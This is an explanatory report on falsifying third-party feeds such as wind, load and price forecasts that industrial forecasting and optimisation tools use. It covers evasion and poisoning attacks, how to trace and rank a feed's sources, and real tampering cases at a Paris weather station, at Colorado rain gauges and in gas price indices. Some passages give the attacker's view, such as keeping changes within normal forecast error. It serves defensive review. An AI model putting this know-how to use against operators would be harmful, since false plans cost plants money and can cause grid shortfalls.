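# Adversarial manipulation of third-party data feeds used by industrial AI forecasting and optimisation

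## What outside data industrial forecasting tools use and how it can be falsified

Industrial forecasting and optimisation tools predict a quantity on which a business depends, such as tomorrow's electricity price or next month's demand for cement, and then choose a plan based on the prediction. Factories use them to decide when to run energy-hungry equipment, utilities to decide which power stations to start, and traders to decide what to buy. Few operators produce all the data these tools need. They get weather forecasts, market prices, grid forecasts and ship positions from public bodies and commercial suppliers, usually by automatic download. A regular supply of outside data like this is called a *third-party feed*. Someone who alters a feed can change the plan without entering the operator's own systems, because the tool will process the false data as it would process accurate data.

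### From feed to decision

A feed enters a *forecasting model*, which combines it with the operator's own records and returns a prediction. An *optimiser* then turns the prediction into a schedule, purchase or machine setting that stays within the plant's limits. The company then carries out this plan, for example by heating a furnace or placing an order, in some cases without anyone checking it first.

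In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) traced how a temperature forecast affects the running of a power grid. The grid operator feeds temperature forecasts, past consumption and calendar data into a model that predicts the load, which is the total electricity that customers draw. The day before delivery, an optimisation called unit commitment uses the load forecast to decide which generators to switch on. The next day, economic dispatch divides the actual load among the running generators. If a false temperature forecast makes the load forecast too low, too few generators will be running. The operator first uses up its reserve and may then have to cut customers off.

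Other feeds lead to other decisions in the same way:

| Feed | What the operator predicts from it | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Demand for electricity or heat | Which generators or boilers to start |
| Past electricity prices | Tomorrow's price, hour by hour | When to charge a large battery |
| Commodity prices | Cost of raw material | When a smelter buys copper concentrate, and how much |
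| Forecasts of grid load, wind and solar output | Tomorrow's electricity price | When an electrolysis plant runs hard |
| Ship positions | Arrival of a cargo | How fast a refinery draws down its crude oil tanks |
| Road traffic data | Delivery times | When a concrete works loads its trucks |

### An electrolysis plant that follows the price

One example is a plant that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. It normally draws 100 MW and supplies hydrogen at a constant rate to a methanol plant. Within an hour, it can increase its power use to 125 MW or reduce it to about 26 MW. It can also shut down completely, and its tank holds about 23 hours of normal production. The plant can therefore make hydrogen when electricity is cheap and use stored hydrogen when electricity is expensive. Shifting electricity use in time to follow prices or the needs of the grid is called *demand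 response*. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) gives these figures and tests this and three other electrolysis processes with falsified price forecasts.

The plant buys its power on the German day-ahead market, an auction that closes at noon and sets the prices for the following day. The plant has to plan before it knows those prices, so it forecasts them. The forecasting model takes five inputs: the public day-ahead forecasts of grid load, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar output, and the prices of the day before. Wind and solar power cost almost nothing to run, so the price depends largely on how much load they leave for other power stations, and it is low on a windy, sunny Sunday. Kortmann and Cramer trained a small neural network to predict all 24 hourly prices at once. They used German data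 for 2023 and 2024, holding back November 2024 as a test.

The optimiser then chooses the power *p* for each hour so as to make the expected bill as small as possible:

f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f₂₄p₂₄

Here *f* is the forecast price in each hour. The schedule must stay within the plant's power range and the tank's capacity, meet the day's production target, and leave the tank as full at the end of the day as it was at the start. The plant's actual bill is the same sum with the real prices in place of *f*. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the real price of power is €40 per MWh at three in the morning and €120 at six in the evening. Someone lowers the wind forecast for the night and raises it for the evening, so the model predicts €90 for the night hour and €70 for the evening one. The plant moves 25 MWh of consumption from night to evening and pays €2,000 more for the same amount of hydrogen.

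The optimiser uses the forecast price to calculate the bill, but not to set any of the limits. A false price can therefore make this plant buy at the wrong time, but it cannot make the optimiser plan for 140 MW or an overflowing tank. The grid operator in Chen and colleagues' study is more vulnerable because its optimiser has to match generation to the forecast load. A false load forecast changes that limit, so a plan that satisfies every limit can still supply too little power on the day. It is useful for anyone judging such a tool to find out early whether each forecast affects the bill or a limit.

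The load, wind and solar forecasts come from the public data platform of ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) requires those companies to supply them. The load forecast is due two hours before the day-ahead market closes, but the wind and solar forecasts are due only at 18:00, six hours after the German auction ends and well after the actual prices are published. The plant's model therefore works only if the grid companies publish earlier than they must, or if the plant buys an early wind and solar forecast from a commercial supplier. Kortmann and Cramer assume the forecasts are available, but a plant that has to buy them must trust one more supplier.

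### The vocabulary of attack

A *perturbation* is the change an attacker makes to an input, such as adding 2 GW to the evening's onshore wind forecast. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classifies such attacks partly by the stage at which they occur.

An *evasion attack* alters the inputs of a model that is already trained. For example, if an attacker raises tomorrow's wind forecast, the model predicts a low evening price and the plant buys electricity for that evening. A *poisoning attack* alters the data from which a model learns. If the plant retrains its price model every month on stored feeds, an attacker who edits the archive can teach the model that wind hardly lowers the price, and its forecasts will then be wrong even on days when every input is correct. In a tool that retrains, evasion can turn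 into poisoning without further effort from the attacker, because the false wind forecast is stored and used in the next round of training. A plant that discovers a falsified forecast therefore has to correct its archive as well.

The attacker may want the forecast to be wrong in any way (an untargeted attack) or want a particular forecast (a targeted attack), such as an inverted price curve that makes expensive hours look cheap.

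An attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, for example because a contractor who built the plant's price model kept a copy. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs, or send it inputs and see what comes back. Outsiders can't query the plant's own model, but if the plant rents its price forecast from an online service, the attacker can become a customer of the same service.

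Researchers define black-box attacks differently. Chen and colleagues call their attacks black-box, although their attacker knows the type of model and, in one version, has the same historical data as the operator. Vassilev and colleagues' definitions would put these attacks closer to *gray-box*, their term for everything between black-box and white-box. A gray-box attack is the likely case for the example plant, because historical load, wind, solar output and prices are public and anybody can train a substitute model on them. Kortmann and Cramer gave their attacker the full model, but they concede that a real attacker would have difficulty getting it.

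Power engineers use the term *false data injection* for feeding falsified values into estimation or forecasting. The term comes from work on state estimation, which grid operators use to infer the condition of the network from meter readings. If someone overwrites a solar forecast on its way to the plant, a power engineer would call it false data injection and a machine-learning researcher would call it an evasion attack. Many authors use the terms interchangeably, so a literature search needs to include both.

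The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change an attacker allows himself so as to stay plausible. If x is the true list of 24 hourly wind values and x′ the altered one, the attacker keeps

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for some measure of the size of the change, such as the largest change in any single hour, the sum of the changes over the day, or the number of hours changed. The choice depends on the check that the attacker expects to face. An ε from one paper is therefore hard to compare with an ε from another. Chen and colleagues set limits of 1 to 5 °F on the change to any one temperature value. Kortmann and Cramer used rescaled inputs, in which ε = 1 is roughly one standard deviation, and took 0.1 as the largest ε an attacker could use unnoticed. They chose 0.1 by looking at plots of the altered inputs and did not run a detector, so it is only a reasonable guess at what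 a person would fail to notice.

Even a small change can be detectable if it produces an impossible value, such as solar output at midnight. Kortmann and Cramer removed such values from their attacks, along with negative ones.

### Error, fault, drift or attack

Suppose the plant received a forecast of 30 GW of onshore wind for 6 p.m., and the grid companies later report 24 GW. The difference between a feed's value and a later measurement, or a second source, is the *residual*. Here it is 6 GW, and the plant can learn very little about what happened from that number alone.

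A wrong weather forecast may be an ordinary forecast error, as when a front arrives later than forecasters expected. In that case, the supplier sent the data it intended to send, and the feed has no fault to repair.

An unexpected number in a feed may come from a fault at the supplier, whose program sent yesterday's file again or shifted every hour by one when the clocks changed. The number delivered is then not what the forecasters predicted. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, gives a similar example, in which a data element switches from miles to kilometres somewhere upstream. It lists this as a cause of drift, because the statistics of the input have changed. For a plant, it seems more useful to treat faults separately from drift, because a fault is fixed with a corrected file, and retraining on the faulty one only teaches the model the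 mistake.

In the narrower sense, *drift* means that every number is still correct, but the world no longer matches the data used to build the model. For example, turbine owners may now switch off more often when prices turn negative, so output falls below what the wind would allow. The plant's own price model also drifts, because as Germany adds solar panels, prices at noon on sunny days are lower than those the model learned.

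Or the forecasters expected 24 GW, and someone changed the figure to 30.

The agencies' rule of thumb for separating drift from poisoning is weak in both directions. It says that slow, gradual change points to drift and abrupt, dramatic change to an attack, since intruders often want a large effect quickly. But abrupt changes can be innocent, as were the switched unit in the agencies' own example and the German market's move from hourly to quarter-hourly trading in October 2025, which no model trained on data from 2023 and 2024 could have predicted. An attacker who limits how much he alters the data also avoids abrupt changes on purpose, for example by raising the wind forecast a little more each week. The rule is therefore better suited to detecting sabotage than manipulation that earns money for as long as nobody notices.

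Comparing the received file with the supplier's original copy helps more. If they differ, the file changed after the supplier issued it. If they match, the plant can rule out tampering in transit, but not tampering before the supplier made its forecast. Later measurements also help, but they arrive long after the plant has bought its power. Under the European Commission's regulation, figures for actual load and actual or estimated wind and solar output are due within an hour after the period they cover.

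### How a feed differs from the plant's own sensors

The plant also depends on its own instruments, which can fail or be tampered with too. But a technician can recalibrate a suspect tank gauge or mount a second one beside it, while nobody at the plant can check a wind forecast for the North Sea this way.

The plant also does not see everything that went into the numbers it downloads. *Week ahead Total Load Forecast per Day*, a help page for ENTSO-E's platform, describes that forecast as an estimate based on the load on similar past days that takes account of the weather and other influences. If the day-ahead version is built in the same way, a weather forecast that the plant has never downloaded still affects its price forecast. Chen and colleagues regard outside weather services as easier to attack than the trained model, because operators often keep the model safe but have to get weather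 data from someone else. The law gives users little help, because the regulation makes the grid companies and ENTSO-E liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and never for a user's lost profit.

A false value at the source of a public forecast reaches everyone who uses that forecast, whereas a falsified tank gauge disrupts only one plant. This wide reach is partly why traders have reported false deals to the compilers of price indices. Having many users makes it more likely that somebody will notice, but two plants that compare their data will find the same false number and may take the match as reassurance. If enough plants then shift production into the hours that wrongly appear cheap, their combined demand could raise the price in those hours and add to the loss.

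Attackers can often read the same outside data that the forecasting tools use. ENTSO-E's platform is free to the public, and the regulation requires it to keep data available for at least five years, with updates time-stamped and archived. An attacker can use this history to work out how far wind forecasts usually miss on a November evening and choose a change that stays inside that range. An attacker would have to break into the plant first to learn as much about the tank gauge.

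## Tracing each feed to its source and judging who could alter it

The hydrogen plant downloads its wind forecast from ENTSO-E's platform, but the German grid companies produce the forecast. They use forecasts bought from commercial weather firms, and those firms start from the output of public weather centres. Someone could alter the data at any of these organisations. Tracing a feed means identifying each organisation and finding out what it would take to change the data there.

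### How to trace a feed

The first step is to list all the data the tool takes from outside. Documentation is often out of date, so it is safer to compile the list from the download programs and the network log. The list should include data that the tool reads only during retraining, and any backup feed that takes over when the usual one fails. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government cyber security agency, advises organisations that use AI to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. This matters for data feeds because the data often come from a subcontractor.

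Next, the reviewer traces each feed back one link at a time. A feed that depends on the weather usually starts at an instrument, such as a satellite or a wind gauge. An agency collects the readings. A forecasting centre combines them with a short-range forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, a step called *data assimilation*, and then calculates the weather to come. A reseller turns the result into a product, such as expected wind power. The plant's software requests the product through a programming interface and saves it locally. The reviewer stops at an instrument, a market transaction, or a supplier who will not say where its data comes from, and lists that refusal too.

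ENTSO-E's *Detailed Data Descriptions* (2014) makes part of this easy by naming, for each series on the platform, a primary owner and a data provider, which submits the figures and may be a different organisation. In *FAQ EU Transparency Regulation*, the German grid companies explain that many of the platform's figures come from power producers and large consumers, some of whom submit them through a third party such as the energy exchange EEX. A company can therefore be the source of figures used in a market where it trades. The chain also varies by country. In Austria, according to *Generation forecast*, the grid company APG calculates wind and solar output with its own models from weather data, so tracing those figures means going through APG to its weather supplier.

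The third step is to look for a *shared upstream source*, a single origin for several feeds that appear separate. The shared source is sometimes obvious. Open Power System Data (2020), a free collection of European electricity data, includes load series whose names identify ENTSO-E's platform as their source. A plant that checks these series against ENTSO-E's is comparing two copies of the same data.

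It is harder to tell which weather firm is behind each forecast. *Wind- und Solarstrom-Prognosen für Direktvermarkter* (2024), a brochure from the weather firm UBIMET for companies that sell wind and solar power, states that UBIMET has supplied all four German grid companies for years. If the hydrogen plant bought UBIMET's forecast as a check on the public one, the same firm could be behind both. The brochure is advertising, and the grid companies may well use other suppliers too, but the plant has good reason to ask who supplies the public forecast.

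Combining several forecasts doesn't solve this. Grid companies have long combined forecasts, and *Best marketing for renewable energies* (2012) describes software for this that the German research organisation Fraunhofer developed with TenneT, one of the four. Suppose three firms would each forecast 24 GW of wind for 6 p.m., and two of them rely on the same weather model. If someone falsifies that model's output so that both firms forecast 30 GW, the average of the three rises to 28 GW. The median, which people often use because a single outlier has little effect on it, rises to 30 GW.

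If suppliers won't name their sources, the reviewer can compare the feeds' past behaviour. Large errors in the same hours are weak evidence of a common origin, because a late weather front surprises every forecaster. The same missing hour, or the same value repeated by mistake, is much stronger evidence.

The last step is to work out what access someone would need to alter the data at each link. A change at an early link reaches many users, though later processing may dilute it. Someone who alters the data at a late link, such as the plant's own download, reaches only that plant but can tailor the change to it. Checksums and digital signatures help only with the late links because, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns, they don't detect changes made before publication.

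### The example plant's feeds

This table applies the procedure to the plant's five inputs, with the wind and solar forecasts together in one column.

| Link | Wind and solar forecasts | Load forecast | Yesterday's prices | What someone needs to alter the data there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Satellites, weather stations, meters at wind and solar farms | Grid meters, and weather instruments if the forecast uses the weather | Bids from buyers and sellers | Control of a satellite's data or of many ground instruments; for prices, enough money to move the auction |
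| Weather centre | Public weather services | The same, if the forecast uses the weather | None | Write access inside the centre |
| Specialist forecaster | UBIMET and perhaps others | Unknown | None | A member of staff or a stolen login at the firm |
| Publisher | Four grid companies, each for its own area | The same four companies | The power exchange | A member of staff or a stolen login at one of them |
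| Platform | ENTSO-E | ENTSO-E | ENTSO-E | Write access at ENTSO-E, or the login that a company uses to submit data |
| Download | The plant's connection | The plant's connection | The plant's connection | Control of the connection, or of the setting that holds the download address |
| Local store | The plant's database | The plant's database | The plant's database | A password at the plant |

All five inputs pass through the last three links, so one false setting in the download program can falsify all of them. At the earlier links, an attacker would have to compromise several organisations to do the same. If the plant buys an early wind and solar forecast, the seller replaces the grid companies and the platform in the first column.

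Someone who moves the auction with large bids changes the real price, so the plant receives correct data about a manipulated market. A mismatch between the platform and a grid company's own website does not prove tampering. The German grid companies write in *FAQ EU Transparency Regulation* that wind and solar values can differ because their websites also have to follow national rules.

### Who might alter a feed

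A trader who wants to move the market price cannot do it by fooling one hydrogen plant, because the 25 MW that the plant can add in an hour is about a two-thousandth of Germany's average load. He would therefore target a figure that the whole market uses, either by breaking in where it originates or by misreporting data that his own company supplies. He already has a price model, and the false value only has to last until the auction closes at noon, but it has to look plausible to rivals who compare it with their own forecasts.

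Someone who works for a forecasting firm, a grid company or the plant already has the access that outsiders must steal, and probably knows which checks the data goes through. The motive may be a grievance or a payment from one of the other attackers. Logs are the main limit on how long an insider can continue, because they may link a change to a user, but they can be attacked too. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) lists flooding the audit system and forging logs to delay attribution among attackers' goals at different layers of an energy system, and an administrator is well placed to do both.

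A competitor, such as another hydrogen producer, would want to raise this plant's costs without affecting its own. It would have to alter the data at the last links, or at a supplier that serves only this plant, and keep the change small enough to continue for months. The competitor knows the process and can get the market data, but the reward looks poor. In Kortmann and Cramer's simulation, a month of changes within the plausible limit added about €41,000 to a power bill of more than €7 million, and a competitor would benefit only indirectly.

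Extortionists, by contrast, get paid only if the victim knows about the attack. They can announce in advance that Tuesday's solar forecast will contain a particular wrong figure, then demand money not to do it again. They don't need to know the price model, and the figure doesn't have to be plausible. A forecasting firm with hundreds of customers is a better victim than a single plant. Blocking the feed is easier than falsifying it and may work just as well.

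Weather centres use satellites that belong to many countries, so a state may already own the source of a feed. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) point out that an operator could falsify its own satellite's data to harm another country. A state without a suitable satellite could sabotage one from inside, tamper with its transmissions or break into a ground station. Once it has access, a state can wait for a cold week with little wind, when a wrong forecast does most damage. But forecasting centres update their forecasts constantly, so the state would have to keep up the manipulation until the victim acts on the forecast. If its own forecasters use the same satellite, it would also have to keep a clean copy of the data for them.

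There is evidence that outsiders can get into a weather agency's systems. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on AI weather models, cites a 2014 attack on the US agency NOAA in which intruders compromised four websites and satellite images temporarily stopped arriving. Users notice missing images quickly, though, so the attack doesn't show that intruders could alter measurements in secret.

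### What researchers assume about the attacker

Published attack studies make different assumptions about what the attacker can reach. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) considers a local grid that uses load forecasts to plan how to reconnect customers after a blackout. The other three studies in the table concern a grid operator's load forecast, the global weather forecast and the hydrogen plant's price forecast.

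| Study | What the attacker changes | How he reaches it | What he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Temperatures that enter a load forecast | Through an outside weather service | The type of model, and either similar training data or the answers to a limited number of queries |
| Chao and colleagues | A few selected weather values | By intercepting data from an outside weather service | The full model, or only its answers to queries |
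| Imgrund and colleagues | The estimated state of the atmosphere, by amounts that resemble noise | Through one satellite | The full weather model |
| Kortmann and Cramer | Public load, wind and solar forecasts, and yesterday's prices | Left open | The full price model |

Kortmann and Cramer acknowledge that full knowledge of the model is a demanding assumption for the hydrogen plant. It is much easier to meet for AI weather models, because developers have generally published the leading ones. Imgrund and colleagues rely on this, and they concede that an attack would become much harder if developers stopped publishing their models. Similar training data, one of Chen and colleagues' two options, is easy to get for the German power market but may be impossible to get for a utility that keeps its load records private.

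Attacks that rely on querying a model are harder when the model answers less often. Chen and colleagues mention that an attacker could query commercial forecasting services. Chao and colleagues' method needs two queries for every input value it tests, so a day of hourly values for four weather variables takes 192 queries per round. An online service might answer that many in minutes, although an outsider's account may not give access to the model that the service fitted to the victim's data. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries, a low number for a black-box attack, would take about 500 days at a weather centre that issues a forecast every 12 hours.

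The most important assumption in these studies is that an attacker can change the data, but most spend little time on it. Chen and colleagues simply assume that someone can alter a weather service's data. Chao and colleagues argue that weather data is exposed to interception because it travels over outside networks without rigorous cryptographic authentication. The reviewer can check whether that is true of a particular plant. If the download program uses an encrypted connection and verifies the server's identity, someone in between can't change the file unnoticed, so the attacker has to break into either the server or the computer that downloads the file.

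Imgrund and colleagues criticise earlier studies of attacks on renewable energy forecasts, including Chen and colleagues' paper, for assuming that the attacker has direct access to the finished forecasts or to past generation data. They consider corrupted observations more realistic. They are probably right about attacks on the forecast at a weather centre, where the attacker would otherwise have to break into the centre itself. But an industrial user receives the forecast through a reseller, a programming interface and a database, and someone at any of those points can change the finished forecast without corrupting any observations.

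Their own attack also uses a shortcut, because it alters the assimilated state of the atmosphere directly. Someone who controls a satellite can alter only that satellite's readings, which the centre then combines with its other data. They acknowledge this and answer that they kept the changes well below what one satellite could contribute, but that doesn't establish that a satellite operator could produce the exact pattern the attack needs. They also expect AI models to take over data assimilation soon, which would let an attacker work out changes to the raw readings in the same way.

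Both studies also make demanding assumptions about time. Kortmann and Cramer add up the plant's losses over November 2024, so their attacker has to change the inputs every day for a month without anyone noticing. The attacker in Chao and colleagues' study needs only a few hours, but they have to be the hours after a blackout, so the attacker must either cause one or keep access until one happens.

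### Whether public data is more exposed than paid data

Anyone can train a substitute for the plant's price model on public data, but more people also watch that data. *The ENTSO-E Transparency Platform*, an assessment by outside researchers, reports mixed results and a range of shortcomings, so outsiders do examine the platform critically. Those shortcomings also make an attacker's false value somewhat harder to notice, because users accustomed to gaps and odd values may assume it is another routine error.

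A paid feed has fewer readers, and its customers often know less about its origin. In *Market forecasts for wind and solar*, the forecasting firm energy & meteo systems describes its product as based on "a wide range of meteorological models" and real-time measurements. A customer can't tell from that description whether the forecast is independent of the public one. An attacker can also buy a subscription and study the feed.

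Some expert customers do check paid suppliers' forecasts. UBIMET says the German grid companies regularly test forecasts from different suppliers against each other. If such a test measures average accuracy, it will probably miss a short attack. For example, adding 6 GW to the wind forecast in three hours of a year raises the average hourly error for that year by at most about 2 MW.

Having many users helps expose tampering only when they all receive the same false data. If someone alters the plant's own download, no other user sees the change, so public data is no safer than paid data unless the plant compares its copy with someone else's. Comparing copies of public data is at least free. A paid supplier may prepare a separate file for each customer, which lets someone inside the firm alter one customer's data and leave the rest correct. The public forecast is the obvious target for an attacker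 who wants to move the whole market, but the paid feed looks more exposed to an attack on a particular plant.

### Which feeds to secure first

Since a reviewer can't investigate every link at once, a workable order starts with the feeds that nobody can check before the plan is final. Among these, the feed that reaches the most decisions before the first possible check comes first, and ties go to the feed that is easier to alter. Ease comes last because a reviewer can only estimate it, but can work out the other two criteria from a timetable and a list of programs. Feeds that share an upstream source count as one, with their decisions added together. If the plant retrains on stored data, schedules from the retrained model also count towards the feed's total.

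At the hydrogen plant, yesterday's prices go to the bottom of the list, because the plant can compare them with the exchange's published results before it plans. It has no such check for the wind and solar forecasts. The grid companies' own forecasts may come too late for the auction, and the next-day forecast in EEX's *Planned Production Solar and Wind*, another public source, is due only by 16:00 UTC, hours after the auction closes. The first figures for actual output arrive the next day and are partly estimates, which the grid companies extrapolate from a sample of measured installations, according to their *Wind and solar energy projection*.

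The load forecast arrives early enough for the plant to compare copies, but nobody can measure tomorrow's load. A false load forecast could therefore spoil one daily schedule before anyone could check it against what happened, and so could a false wind or solar forecast. Because the potential damage is equal, the feed that is easier to alter ranks higher. Both feeds pass through the plant's own download, but if the plant buys its wind and solar forecasts, the seller's staff could also alter a file meant for this plant alone, so the bought forecast ranks first. If the company ran three such plants, all using the public load forecast but only one using the bought forecast, a false load figure would spoil three schedules a day, and the load forecast would rank first.

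## Recorded cases of tampering with shared measurements and prices

The attacks on forecasting tools described so far took place in simulations. To make money, people have also altered real weather readings and market prices that many others rely on. Farmers in Colorado blocked government rain gauges to collect insurance, and US energy firms reported false trades to the publishers of gas prices. In April 2026, someone seems to have heated a thermometer at a Paris airport to win bets, although nobody has proved it.

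### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Météo-France, the French weather service, runs an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, and pilots and air traffic controllers use its readings. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used this station alone to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, so a single brief high reading could decide a bet.

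*France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times that draws on the station's data, gives the most precise figures. On the evening of 6 April, the recorded temperature jumped by about 4 °C. On 15 April, it peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes that evening. Each jump set the high for the day. No neighbouring station recorded anything similar, according to *Polymarket* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

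Press accounts disagree on the details. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, originally a New York Times story, also cites Météo-France data. *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, gives an earlier time for the first jump. The table converts Fahrenheit figures to Celsius.

| Account | 6 April | 15 April |
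|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | Up 4 °C in the evening | 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes |
| The Spokesman-Review | 17.8 to 21.1 °C at 7 p.m., then a slow fall over an hour | 16.1 °C at 9 p.m., 22.2 °C at 9.30 p.m., 16.1 °C half an hour later |
| Ta Nea | Up about 4 °C in 12 minutes, to 22.5 °C | 18 to 22 °C for a few minutes |
| Clubic | Up 4 °C in 12 minutes from about 6.30 p.m., down again five minutes later | 22 °C |

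Some of these differences are probably harmless. The Spokesman-Review's times for 15 April are half an hour apart, so a 12-minute rise would look like a 30-minute one. Ta Nea's starting point of 18 °C may be the previous day's high, since Clubic describes the 22 °C reading as four degrees above the day before. Euronews (2026) dates the second jump to 19 April, but that was the day Polymarket switched to another station. The peak on 6 April remains uncertain, between 21 and 22.5 °C.

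Polymarket's users bet about $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures, more than double the usual amount on each day. Late bets on a higher temperature were cheap. Shortly before 6 p.m. on 6 April, the odds implied a 95% chance that 18 °C would remain the day's high, according to Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*, a Romanian report relaying French television. One user, whose account was two days old, then won $14,000 on a stake of a few dozen dollars. Clubic puts the win at $16,500.

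On 15 April, one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18 °C would not be the high. Ta Nea reports that the analysis firm Bubblemaps found a trader who bet shortly before the jump and made 180 times the stake. If this was the same bet, the stake was about $120. Ta Nea also attributes the wins on both days, about $34,000 in all, to a single user, but the other accounts don't confirm that it was one person.

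The first jump triggered a phone alert for Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather risk company in Paris. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out when a measurement crosses a threshold, so he was already watching the station. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, discussed the jump on its forum, where some suspected a user error. After the second jump, nine days later, members noticed the bets. Hallali and others reported the readings to Météo-France. Its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the service then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. Antena 3 reports that the complaint is based partly on physical observations of an instrument, but Météo-France has not said what its technicians saw.

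The temperature jumps, the bets and the complaint are established. There is strong reason to suspect that someone heated the sensor, because the jumps occurred at only one station and two meteorologists found them hard to explain naturally. Tampering would also have been easy, as Clubic describes a one-metre-high barrier beside a public road and no camera pointed at the station. Hallali also mentions a sharp fall in humidity on 15 April, but this is weak further evidence of tampering, since warming air by five degrees lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter whatever the cause. The hair dryer mentioned in many headlines is a guess from online forums.

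No one has shown that the winners tampered with the readings. A trader watching the live readings could have bet on the new high after the jump but before others reacted, and a bet placed before the jump could have been luck. Michigan Public (2026) reported that suspicion grew when a winner deleted their account after local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May 2026 and assigned it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. No arrest or charge appears to have been made public since. Polymarket says it is talking to the prosecutors. It did not reverse the payouts, and it now uses the thermometer at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so its bets still depend on a single station.

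The effect of such a reading on an industrial tool depends on which figure the tool takes from the station. On 15 April the false reading raised the day's high by 3.1 °C. It raised the day's average by only about 0.1 °C, if the Spokesman-Review's figures are right and the temperature rose and fell steadily. A model that predicts electricity demand from the daily high would have had a far larger input error than one that uses the average. A simple range check on the high would not have caught the false reading, because 22 °C is an ordinary temperature for Paris in April. The jump was obvious only in the minute-by-minute readings or when compared with readings from other stations.

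Industrial users of a weather station also can't control who bets on its readings, and this kind of betting is growing. Trading in weather and climate on Kalshi, another betting platform, has grown by 500% in a year and is on pace to reach $1.1 billion annually, according to company figures cited in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026). In August 2026, Kalshi began settling bets on New York's daily high temperature with data from a commercial supplier, The Weather Company, instead of the US National Weather Service. This change removes the incentive to tamper with the old thermometer only if the supplier's figure doesn't depend on that thermometer's readings.

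### Rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas

The Colorado farmers had insurance for grazing land that pays according to measured rainfall, whatever happens to the grass. According to the Colorado Sun, which reconstructed the case from court files and interviews, the government divides the area into squares 17 miles wide, each with at least four reliable weather stations. A farmer chooses two months and a threshold, such as 80% of the long-term average, and the policy pays if the measured rainfall is below that threshold. A farmer whose land gets enough rain while the gauges show a drought can collect the insurance and still have a good crop.

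The rain gauges have a small bucket that tips and sends a signal after each hundredth of an inch of rain. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado reports in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* that Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others kept gauges from recording rain between July 2016 and June 2017. They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets. A covered gauge sends no signal, like a working gauge on a dry day, so the fault can't be detected from the reading alone.

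By the end of June 2017, the two farmers had collected about $3 million. Both later pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six, and they had to repay $3.1 million. They paid another $3.5 million to settle civil claims. The repayment and settlement total $6.6 million, about twice what they gained. The Colorado Sun mistakenly describes that total as false insurance payouts.

The first damage The Colorado Sun describes is cut wires that a maintenance crew found at Syracuse, Kansas, on New Year's Day 2017. In March a National Weather Service employee found a hole punched in one gauge, and a cake pan was found on top of another. More than a dozen repair tickets followed through the end of April. Forecasters had also noticed storms that left no rain in the gauges, but they looked for technical faults. Jennifer Stark, the service's regional head, recalled that nobody on her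 staff had considered that people might be responsible. Investigators at the Department of Agriculture had meanwhile noticed suspicious insurance claims. When they contacted the weather service in early 2017, the two agencies could connect the broken gauges with people who profited from them.

Profiting from the false drought did not by itself prove involvement, because other farmers in the same squares may have been paid without knowing about the tampering. An investigator at a factory or utility would face the same difficulty after a false price or forecast, because anyone who happened to hold the right market position would also gain.

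Having four stations per square gave less protection against tampering than it might seem, because people could drive from one gauge to the next before a storm. Extra gauges help much more against a random fault, since the others will probably keep working. A plant that compares two thermometers on unguarded sites nearby is similarly exposed to tampering.

### False trades in natural gas price indices

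Energy traders could tamper with gas prices without touching an instrument, because price publishers asked them for data. These publishers collect reports of trades and calculate an index, or reference price, for gas at each of many pipeline hubs. Contracts worth billions of dollars used such indices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CFTC settles natural gas fixing charges against Williams, EnCana* (2003).

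CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Imposes a Total of $50 Million* (2004) reports that the US futures regulator found six companies had sent false reports. From at least January 1999 to June 2002, staff at Aquila Merchant Services faxed and emailed publishers of price indices reports of invented trades, and of real trades with the price or volume changed, to try to move the indices in favour of the company's own trading positions. The regulator made the same finding about e prime, a Denver company, for April 2000 to September 2002. It charged the other four with false reporting only. All six settled without admitting or denying the findings.

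Suppose a publisher calculates a gas price index by averaging ten real trades of equal size, each at $5.00 per unit. A trader then falsely reports an eleventh trade of the same size at $5.50, which raises the index to about $5.05. If his company has a contract to sell a million units at the index price, it earns about $45,000 more. The false price only has to be slightly higher than the real ones, and the publisher expects prices to vary.

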